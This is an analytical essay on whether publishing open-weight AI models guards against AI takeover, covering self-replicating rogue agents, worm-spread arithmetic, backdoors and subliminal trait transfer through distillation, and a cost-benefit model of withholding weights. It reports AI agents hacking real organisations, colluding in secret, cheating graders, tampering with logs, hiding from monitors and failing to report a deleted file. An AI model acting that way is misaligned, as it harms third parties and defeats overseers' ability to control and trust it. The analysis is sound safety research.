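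Large models are slow to copy, and copying them is easy to notice. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes, which take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving this much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself currently because of the resources it needs. Smaller models are easier to hide, and an agent that queries a model on another machine does not have to move a model at all.

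Neither study required the agents to pay for anything. At Palisade's prices, running Qwen3.6-27B on a rented chip costs $24 to $48 a day, which an agent would have to earn or steal. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. Anthropic reports that, to buy one, the model tried to use online payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service instead. An agent that needed to rent chips for weeks would have a harder time, because there are few free substitutes and a cloud company can suspend a customer whose payments look stolen.

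The researchers in the Toronto experiment did not try to remove the agents while they were spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can hide. It says familiar measures, such as isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing flaws, would still stop the spread. Defenders would have had time to act, because the worm had to query the model hundreds of times for each target and so took about five days to reach half the network. But a partial clean-up might not be enough, because surviving copies could reinfect the repaired machines.

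Not all defenders would use that time. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to produce a new copy. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of an AI agent copying itself from victim to victim outside a laboratory and keeping itself running. Some people expected many by now. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, had the first such agents appearing in mid-2026, after the release of capable open models, and reaching about 100,000 by November. Most would be earning money, and about 3% would be trying to cause destruction. Somebody would very likely have noticed a population of that size, but a few dozen agents on neglected servers could easily have gone unnoticed. The lack of known cases is therefore better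 evidence against rapid growth than against any such agents existing.

### How much power such agents would have

In November 2024, METR described rogue replication as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Leading companies once treated the ability to replicate autonomously as an important warning sign, but now give it less weight. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues recount that the company reduced it to a checkpoint in October 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

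Models became much better at the task over the same period, so a missing ability does not explain why the companies dropped these triggers. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives a better reason to worry less. He accepts that misaligned open models might spread across the internet by themselves, but doubts that they would gain much power by doing so. He is more worried about power grabs by AIs that people have placed inside influential institutions.

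An agent on a stolen server is in a much weaker position than an AI that works for a ministry or a leading laboratory. The agent has to hide from the server's owner, loses its access whenever someone reinstalls the software, and can't sign a contract or give an order that anyone has to obey. The institution's AI has a budget, confidential information and colleagues who act on its advice, and its owners pay for its electricity.

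Suppose that 100,000 rogue agents did exist, and that a leading developer could run a million copies of a model four times as good. If quality and numbers count equally, the rogue agents would be equivalent to 25,000 of the leader's copies, giving the leader a 40-to-one advantage. The rogue agents would also not be united, since different people would have launched them for different purposes.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more alarmed. According to Futurism, he warns that the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. He and Ngo may both be right, since an agent that nobody can remove may still be unable to make anyone do anything.

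Ngo's argument is weaker if the two dangers combine. A misaligned AI inside a leading company could use its position to get money and information, and use open-weight helpers outside the company to keep some of its activity out of the company's logs. The helpers would not need much power. His argument also covers only power, and an agent without much power could still help start a pandemic that killed a great many people.

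Economic damage does not require power either. In a study that ended in January 2026, Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and skilled forecasters in each round. They asked participants to imagine that open-weight AI models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the very powerful attacks that the worst worms depend on. In this scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose twofold to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

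Those worms would be ordinary programs that people wrote with AI's help, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many AI agents would run uncontrolled. They do suggest that misuse of a published model could be very expensive even if no agent ever spread by itself. Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that an open model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the condition in their survey. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Those tests did not measure the ability to build such worms, but the survey's assumption is no longer remote.

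### Closed models misbehave too

Developers also lost control of agents in 2026 without anyone publishing weights. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth case, from January. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

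In the worst of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept stating in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise.

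Britain's AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking exercise by seven models in July. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 harmful actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

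These agents did not become independent. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything beyond the task, and none of AISI's agents tried to break out of the test environment. But the incidents weaken any claim that keeping weights closed keeps AI agents under control. The models involved were also more capable than any open model at the time.

But the developer or tester of a closed model can respond to such an incident in ways that nobody can with downloaded copies. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases and found no others as severe. Nobody holds comparable records for a published model. Anthropic can also cut off customers who misuse its models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and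 August 2026.

A developer can also replace the model with a safer one. When Anthropic re-created parts of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, which is still high. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. With an open model, anyone who preferred the more reckless version could keep using it.

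None of these powers helps until somebody notices the problem. The agents in AISI's test had been misbehaving for three days before the alert, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a rogue AI controlled the developer's own systems, the power to withdraw a model might be useless. Publishing weights is meant as a hedge against that situation, in which closed weights lose much of their advantage.

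### From one launch to many agents

The number of agents a release adds can be roughly modelled like the spread of a disease. Let *n* be the number of suitable machines an agent attacks before someone removes it, and *p* the chance that each attack produces a working copy. The agent then leaves an average of *R* = *np* new copies. If *R* is less than one, each agent someone launches leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents in total, including the first. If *R* is more than one, the number can keep growing until the agents run out of targets or defenders get better at removing them.

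Suppose an agent can attack ten suitable machines before someone removes it.

| Chance that an attack produces a copy | New copies per agent | Total agents from one launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 6% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 33% | 3.3 | Can keep growing |

The last three rates come from Palisade's tests on easy targets. The first rate is a guess at what Qwen3.6-27B might achieve if real targets were about ten times as hard. Raising the rate from 3% to 6% adds roughly one agent per launch, while raising it from 6% to 9% adds seven or eight. So the same improvement in a model can be almost harmless or very serious, depending on how close the agents already are to replacing themselves. Nobody has measured either number on the real internet.

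Faster removal reduces the number of agents. If defenders removed each agent after five attacks instead of ten, a success rate of 9% would lead to 1.8 agents per launch instead of ten. Better detection would reduce the number for every model that is already public, whereas withholding a new model would leave the existing ones as dangerous as before.

As with protection, the number of agents a release adds depends on how the new model compares with the best one people can already run on the same hardware. Suppose people would launch 50 uncontrolled agents a year with the models now available, and each launch leads to 2.5 agents, making 125 in total. A new model that needs the same chips and spreads no better adds none, unless it leads more people to launch agents. A model that raised the success rate from 6% to 9% would bring the total to 500, adding 375. A smaller model with the same success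 rate could also add agents, because more machines could run it and each agent would find more targets.

Small, capable models are likely to add the most agents that spread by themselves, because an agent that needs several of the best data-centre chips will find few places to copy itself. The models that do most to narrow the leader's advantage are usually very large, which is somewhat reassuring. But releasing a large model can still lead to capable small ones, because other developers can train a small model on its outputs (distillation). A criminal could also run the large model on rented machines and have it direct smaller agents elsewhere.

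Palisade has published the software for its experiments, so a developer can run the same test on a new model and on the best existing model of similar size. The test should use versions with their safeguards removed, since anyone who wanted to launch an uncontrolled agent would remove them. It should also include targets with ordinary monitoring and someone trying to remove the copies, because a model that spreads only through undefended machines may never produce enough copies to replace the ones defenders remove.

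## Whether many copies would act as independent checks

Most people who download a model will never release an uncontrolled agent. The case for publication depends on these people, because their copies are supposed to monitor the leader's system and resist it if it goes wrong. But if a million people download one model, they all have the same weights, so a fault in the original may be in every copy.

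### Many owners, one design

Spreading copies of a model among many owners guards against one owner using it to seize power. If the head of a company orders its AI to help with a coup, the copies on other people's machines don't receive the order, and their owners can tell them to work against the coup. This protection works even if the copies are identical, because the threat comes from the person giving the orders.

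Using models with different designs guards against the faults of any one model. Different people need to train the models separately, with different data and methods, so that a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others. One company could get some of this protection by training two unrelated models and using each to check the other, but the company would still control both.

| Arrangement | Guards against an ambitious owner | Guards against a faulty model |
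|---|---|---|
| One company runs one model | No | No |
| One company runs several separately trained models | No | Partly |
| One company publishes its only model | Yes | No |
| Several developers publish separately trained models | Yes | Partly |

Even the protection against an ambitious owner can fail if that owner trained the model. A developer could give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger, such as a name. Every downloaded copy would then contain a behaviour that serves the developer, and the person running the copy could use it for years without encountering the trigger.

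### How ten checks become one

Suppose ten models examine the leader's system for a serious fault, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single model.

Real models would be somewhere in between, but even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of using many models. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a blind spot that all ten share, and the rest of each model's 10% chance of missing the fault is independent. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding ten more models with the same shared weakness would leave it at about 1%.

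Independence also makes warnings easier to believe. If each of ten independent models raises a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one will do so 65% of the time, and people would soon stop listening. Waiting until three models agreed would cut false alarms to 7%. If each model also misses a real fault 10% of the time, the chance of missing one under this rule would be only about one in 2.7 million. Waiting for three to agree would not reduce false alarms from ten copies that err together, because whenever one raised a false alarm, the others would too.

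Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, and giving them different inputs can make their answers vary more. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine had to choose a service with limited capacity. The researchers gave the agents either one shared random number or a different number each. With OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini, the groups wasted less capacity when the numbers differed, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Different owners would give their copies different instructions and information, which should similarly help when the problem is that every copy picks the same option. It would help less if the model cannot recognise a certain kind of deception at all.

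### Faults that pass from model to model

Distillation can carry a fault from one model to another without any visible sign in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on those lists, which contained no German, and it kept answering in English.

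When they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 harmless ones written for other users, the new model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With twenty times as many of the original lists and no harmless ones, at most 4% of the answers were in German. The harmless lists probably had this effect because they provided a contrast. When every example mentions Michael, nothing teaches the model to connect the German with the name. The researchers got a similar result with a more worrying trait. They trained the model on examples of cheating, under an instruction that asked for it. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7% but did not change the rate under an ordinary instruction.

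Someone who tested only the 5,000 lists would have judged them safe. Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues found that a trait seems to pass through unrelated data like this only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. A rival that distils the leader's model into one it trained from scratch should therefore not pick up traits this way. Its model could still copy faults visible in the leader's answers, such as a habit of cheating.

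Downloaders are in a worse position because they all start from the same model. A bank, a hospital and a ministry might believe they were running three separate checks on the leading system when all three were using Kimi K3.1 Pro under different product names.

### Faults that separate developers share

Models from different companies can also have the same fault, because the companies train them in similar ways. Developers reward models for high scores, which also rewards any trick that raises the score. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs of each model on hacking tasks, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. When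 asked afterwards, most of the models did not admit to doing anything wrong.

Other tests show much more variety. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company also differ. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

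The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%), but far too small to explain a range this wide. So current AI models are not bound to be prone to cheating, and a defender can choose one that cheats much less. However, the seven models that cheated least all have closed weights, which weakens the hedge. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI among the worst.

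Models can check each other independently only if they fail on different occasions, and different failure rates do not show that they do. For example, if two models cheat in 16.6% and 44.1% of runs and their failures are independent, both cheat in about 7.3% of cases (0.166 × 0.441). But with the same two rates, the model that cheats less might cheat only where the other does too, and then both cheat in 16.6% of cases.

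An assessor can test whether a released model would act as an independent check on the leader's model by running both on the same scenarios and counting how often they fail together. If the leader's model fails in 20 of 100 scenarios, and the released model also fails in 15 of those 20, the released model could act as a check in only the other five. A better test would have one model review the record of the other's work, because a model that cheats on its own tasks might still report cheating by another.

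### What fine-tuning by many owners changes

Supporters of open weights could answer that the copies will not stay identical, because their owners will fine-tune them for different purposes. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in important ways, and people have used it to make many variants without safeguards. But those people knew what they wanted to change and could see whether they had succeeded. A hospital that trains its copy on medical notes is not looking for a tendency to deceive people, and there is no particular reason to expect the training to affect one.

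Some faults might disappear by accident, and with a million owners, almost any fault might disappear from a few copies. But nobody would know which copies those were, so the hospital's copy would be a useful check on the leader only if someone had a reason to trust it over the rest. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues do not settle how often faults would disappear this way. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned examples before training, whereas an owner who fine-tunes a published model adds clean examples after the fault is there.

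These results do raise two concerns for owners. First, people often train models on another model's outputs because that is cheaper than writing examples by hand. If the two models share the same base, the outputs can pass on hidden traits. Second, fine-tuning can add faults. Someone could publish a training set that looks harmless and does nothing when tested alone, and owners who combined it with their own clean data might each create the same backdoor. Their copies would then differ in how they write medical notes or legal letters but share a fault that the original did not have.

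Models from two developers are probably more useful to a defender who wants variety than two fine-tuned versions of one model.

### Whether AIs would restrain or join one another

Copies might fail to notice that a system is trying to take over, or they might notice and side with it. The best evidence on the second possibility comes from agents that OpenAI ran in 2026, which found ways to cooperate even though they were supposed to work alone.

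Before the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on its hacking test. About 1,200 of them found one another through a message board that one agent set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some agents lowered their own chance of passing the test to help the group.

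METR (2026) investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, summarises the findings. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the grading program to accept it, and tried to tamper with the program's logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The other 500 or so that used the board did not, but staying out of an attack is a much weaker check than trying to stop it.

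A second case became public in September. Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. The agents used its pages as a message board to trade answers to a timed test and, according to Fortune (2026), tips for hacking and for hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own and says the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

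*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the messages came from 3,700 self-given names over about six weeks. One agent could use several names, so this is not a count of agents. Some posts discussed how to attack the wiki itself or pose as its moderators. Volunteers have since traced similar activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki, but most of these finds are small and much of the evidence is unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

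These agents had strong reasons to cooperate, because they came from one company, were trying to pass the same tests, and usually lost little by helping one another, whereas copies working for a million different owners would have different tasks. Still, the original agents found one another on public websites even though nobody had designed them as a team. If the copies of a published model shared the aims of a misaligned leading system, that system could leave messages where the copies would look, and their owners might not notice. Import AI (2026) predicts that agents will form such collectives more often as they become more capable, and raises the concern that communicating will make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals.

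A shared fault could cause some of the defenders' copies to join the leader, which would be worse than their failing to warn of a takeover. In the earlier example, the leader ran 1,000,000 copies and everyone else ran 200,000, a ratio of five to one. If a quarter of the 200,000 joined the leader, the ratio would be seven to one (1,050,000 to 150,000), and the defenders would not know which of their own copies to trust.

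### Copies that review one another's work

To serve as a check, even a copy with no fault and no wish to join an attack has to look for trouble and act when it finds some. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group. They gave the same job either to one Claude agent or to a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running the same model.

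One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

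Teams of agents chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

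The researchers tried three ways of getting copies to check each other: pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also repeated all three with reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of the six arrangements closed the gap on the sepsis task.

The main reason was that each agent kept to its own part of the job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to another agent. Those differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and have the manager write down what safety required. This brought the teams close to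 the single agent's level on most models in both tasks.

The study used only Claude models, and its teams were building programs, not watching for a takeover. But the agents had been told about the safety goal, and each still left it to the others. A million owners with no common manager would find it even easier to do the same. One hospital security team with a duty to investigate may be a better check than 10,000 copies whose owners assume someone else is watching.

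### Agents that work for different people

The sepsis teams at least shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a limited resource, which is closer to the position of people who download a model. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everybody, using five models and 77 scenarios.

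In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing. As groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

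The agent teams also did worse than the coordinator in milder settings. When the task was to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, and each patient's information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had all the necessary facts by the end, but no agent acted on them in time.

This study measured coordination, not misalignment. It matters to the hedge because defenders would have to coordinate with each other, while the leader's copies would take orders from one place. If 200,000 defending copies lost the same share of their performance as the Opus 5 agents did with the shared budget, they would do the work of about 94,000 (200,000 × 30/64), and a five-to-one disadvantage would become more than ten to one. This estimate is too pessimistic because the leader's million copies would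 also be a team, and teams under one manager had their own problems with sepsis.

### When there is no single winner

In all of these settings, the group could do badly even if no agent was misaligned. Each agent could serve its own user reasonably well and still contribute to a result that suited hardly anyone. The same is true of a takeover in which many systems gradually push humans aside. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked, so even separately trained models would have no fault to catch in one another, and adding more copies would not by itself protect against this kind of takeover.

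Shared rules did help in the experiments. With three extra instructions, including one against offering urgent patients a substitute for a same-day appointment, the Opus 5 clinic teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents stayed separate and needed nobody in overall command, which is encouraging for anyone who wants many AIs and no singleton. But the researchers could give the instructions to every agent. Nobody can do that with published weights, and an owner who gains by ignoring a rule can delete it from their own copy. The rule would have to bind the owners, through laws that some government could enforce.

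## How to weigh the protection against the added danger

An assessor can estimate how much a release would help defenders, how many uncontrolled agents it would add, and how far the copies would share the leader's faults. These estimates have no common unit, so the assessor may still not know whether to approve the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model that compares what a release gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared expected deaths from bioterrorism with expected deaths from takeover. Neither calculation is enough to decide whether to approve a release, but both show which estimates matter most.

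### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model stops people only until they find something about as good. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or wait for another company's release. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains software, has fewer of these options.

Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant chance per unit of time that it ends. Someone who finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year waits 1/*λ* years on average. If they have several independent ways to get a substitute, the rates are added together. The substitute only has to be good enough for the intended purpose, so a model might replace the withheld one for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an attack.

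The model then counts the years for which each group has a suitable model, giving less weight to later years. The baseline uses a discount rate *ρ* of 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Someone who gets access after *T* years and keeps it for good has e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* discounted years of it. Averaged over the random wait, this comes to

*A* = *λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

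A group's discounted access, *A*, rises with the rate *λ* at which it finds substitutes for the model. When the developer withholds the model, determined attackers get more discounted access than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster, as they do in the paper's baseline.

| | Determined attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
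| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access if the model is withheld | 2.088 years | 1.905 years |
| Discounted access if the model is released | 2.857 years | 2.857 years |
| Access that a release adds | 0.769 years | 0.952 years |

If the weights are withheld, defenders lose 0.952 discounted years of access and attackers lose 0.769. This gives attackers an advantage of about 0.18 years, or a little over two months, and means defenders lose about 1.24 times as much access. If a year of access lets attackers do more than 1.24 times the harm that it lets defenders prevent, withholding is still the better policy, even though it widens the gap between the two groups.

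Attackers who would misuse a free model but never steal or build one, whom Commey calls opportunistic, gain the most from a release. Their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so a release gives them almost the full 2.857 years. The argument that attackers will get the capability anyway does not apply to them.

Whether a release helps attackers more than defenders also depends on when an assessor measures the effect. Commey shows that by time *t* a release has added *q*e^(−*λt*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. In the baseline, the model is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With the baseline values, a release adds more to the attackers' capability during the first seven months and more to the defenders' capability after that. Someone worried about an attack next month and someone planning for the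 next three years could therefore use the same figures and disagree.

Withholding a model gives attackers less of an advantage if another developer is likely to publish something similar soon. Suppose such a release would reach both groups after an average of seven months, which adds about 1.7 a year to both rates. The attackers' advantage then falls from 0.18 discounted years to 0.03, or about 11 days. Commey's result therefore matters most for a model that nobody else is about to match. Most recent open-weight releases came from companies with several close competitors, so withholding any one release would probably have made little difference to either group.

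### The rate above which release wins

Which policy is better depends on the other harms and benefits of a release as well as the gap in access. In a simplified version of the model, release is better only if attackers would find substitutes fast enough, and Commey derives the required speed.

Let *H* be the harm, discounted at rate *ρ*, that determined attackers would do if they had the model from the first day. Let *L* be the net loss from a release if those attackers could never find a substitute. *L* includes the harm they would do with the released model and the harm from opportunistic misuse, minus the benefits to defenders and everyone else. If attackers can find substitutes at rate *λ*, they will do a share *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of *H* even if the developer withholds the model. Withholding does not prevent that part, so release is better when the share is larger than *θ* = *L*/*H*, which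 happens when *λ* is above the threshold *λ*\* = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

| Net loss *L* as a share of *H* | Release wins if attackers' rate is above | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 a year | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 0.35 a year | 2.9 years |
| 70% | 0.82 a year | 1.2 years |
| 90% | 3.15 a year | About 4 months |

At the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, attackers would do 73% of the harm anyway, so release is better if *L* is less than 73% of *H*. In some cases there is no threshold. If amateurs could do great harm with the model, *L* may be larger than *H*, and withholding is better no matter how quickly determined attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of release are large enough, *L* is negative and release is always better.

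The threshold is lower if a release brings in many defenders who each protect something different. A thousand maintainers who know their own programs can repair flaws that one large security team would never reach. But Commey counts people as defenders only to the extent that they turn access into protection, and many of the software maintainers who received reports of AI-found flaws in 2026 had no time to fix them.

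### Four policies in 2,048 settings

A fuller version of the model compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the AI model or admits only approved users. Under a defender-first policy, the developer gives the AI model to selected defenders for a period and then publishes the weights. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights at once, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. One assumption is that determined attackers remove safeguards but many opportunists do not. In the baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13%.

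With the baseline figures, the defender-first policy scores best at −1.067, just ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The units are arbitrary, and the best defender-first period is 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit Commey set, so Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over a chosen range for each. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Because nobody knows how likely the different settings are, these percentages are not the chances that each policy is right.

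The results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges, but in 32.3% when they were wider. With the wider ranges, safeguarded open weights were only slightly ahead, at 33.4%. A supporter of release and an opponent could each choose reasonable-looking ranges that favour their side.

How often controlled access was the best option depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for attackers' substitution. So although the paper is about who finds substitutes first, an assessor with limited time might learn more by estimating how many amateurs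 would misuse the model and how much harm they could do.

The general benefits of release, such as privacy, competition and local control, matter about as much. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of settings when these benefits were small and 6.5% when they were large. Commey varied the size of the benefits but always ranked the policies in the same order, from minimally restricted weights with the largest benefit to controlled access with the smallest. Commey calls this ranking the paper's most consequential structural assumption. In many of the settings where release is best, the reasons may therefore be unrelated to security, including protection against takeover.

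### Where a takeover would enter the model

In Commey's model, one laboratory decides what to do with one finished AI model. There are no takeover attempts, no agents that escape from their users, and no races between laboratories. The laboratory never trains a better AI model, so a release cannot shrink its lead or leave it with less time for safety work. The omitted effects are the ones that matter most to the dispute over the hedge.

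An assessor could add some of the takeover risks to Commey's model by hand. The model gives each policy a one-off penalty for rare, lasting losses. For controlled access, Commey mentions losses from a compromise of the provider or from political capture, which are close to what supporters of publishing weights to prevent a takeover fear. The baseline sets this penalty to zero for controlled access, but to 0.38 for safeguarded open weights because nobody can recall the copies. When Commey varied the penalty for controlled access from zero to 0.65, the share of settings in which that policy was best fell from 25.8% in the lowest quarter of values to 12.7% in the highest. Someone who thinks closed development is likely to end in takeover could enter a much larger penalty, and release would rank higher. Someone who expects a release to create many uncontrolled agents could raise the penalty for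 release instead. In both cases the result would depend on the assessor's own assumption, because the model can't estimate these penalties.

Commey considers a special case that is closer to the logic of the hedge, in which a state already has an equally good model. Withholding the weights takes nothing away from that state and deprives defenders of something useful. The only remaining reasons to withhold them are misuse by others and the losses from copies that nobody can recall. A laboratory head who planned to seize power with the company's own AI would be in the same position as that state. In the baseline, such a person has 2.857 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.905. The difference of 0.952 years is about five times the advantage that ordinary attackers get.

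A release would remove all of this advantage only if it included the company's best model, and even then the company would still have more chips. The special case shows why withholding the weights does not protect against the developer itself, but it does not show that published copies would protect against it.

Commey acknowledges that none of the model's important inputs has been measured. The four-to-seven-month lag that Britain's AI Security Institute found on hacking tests is the time between release dates, not the time a particular gang or hospital would need to obtain a substitute and put it to use. A gang might rent servers and have an open model running on the day it comes out, while a hospital might take a year to buy the hardware, get legal approval and train its staff.

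### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt's estimate does include takeover. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a June 2025 essay, he considered AI models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt guessed that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published them and closed models had strong safeguards.

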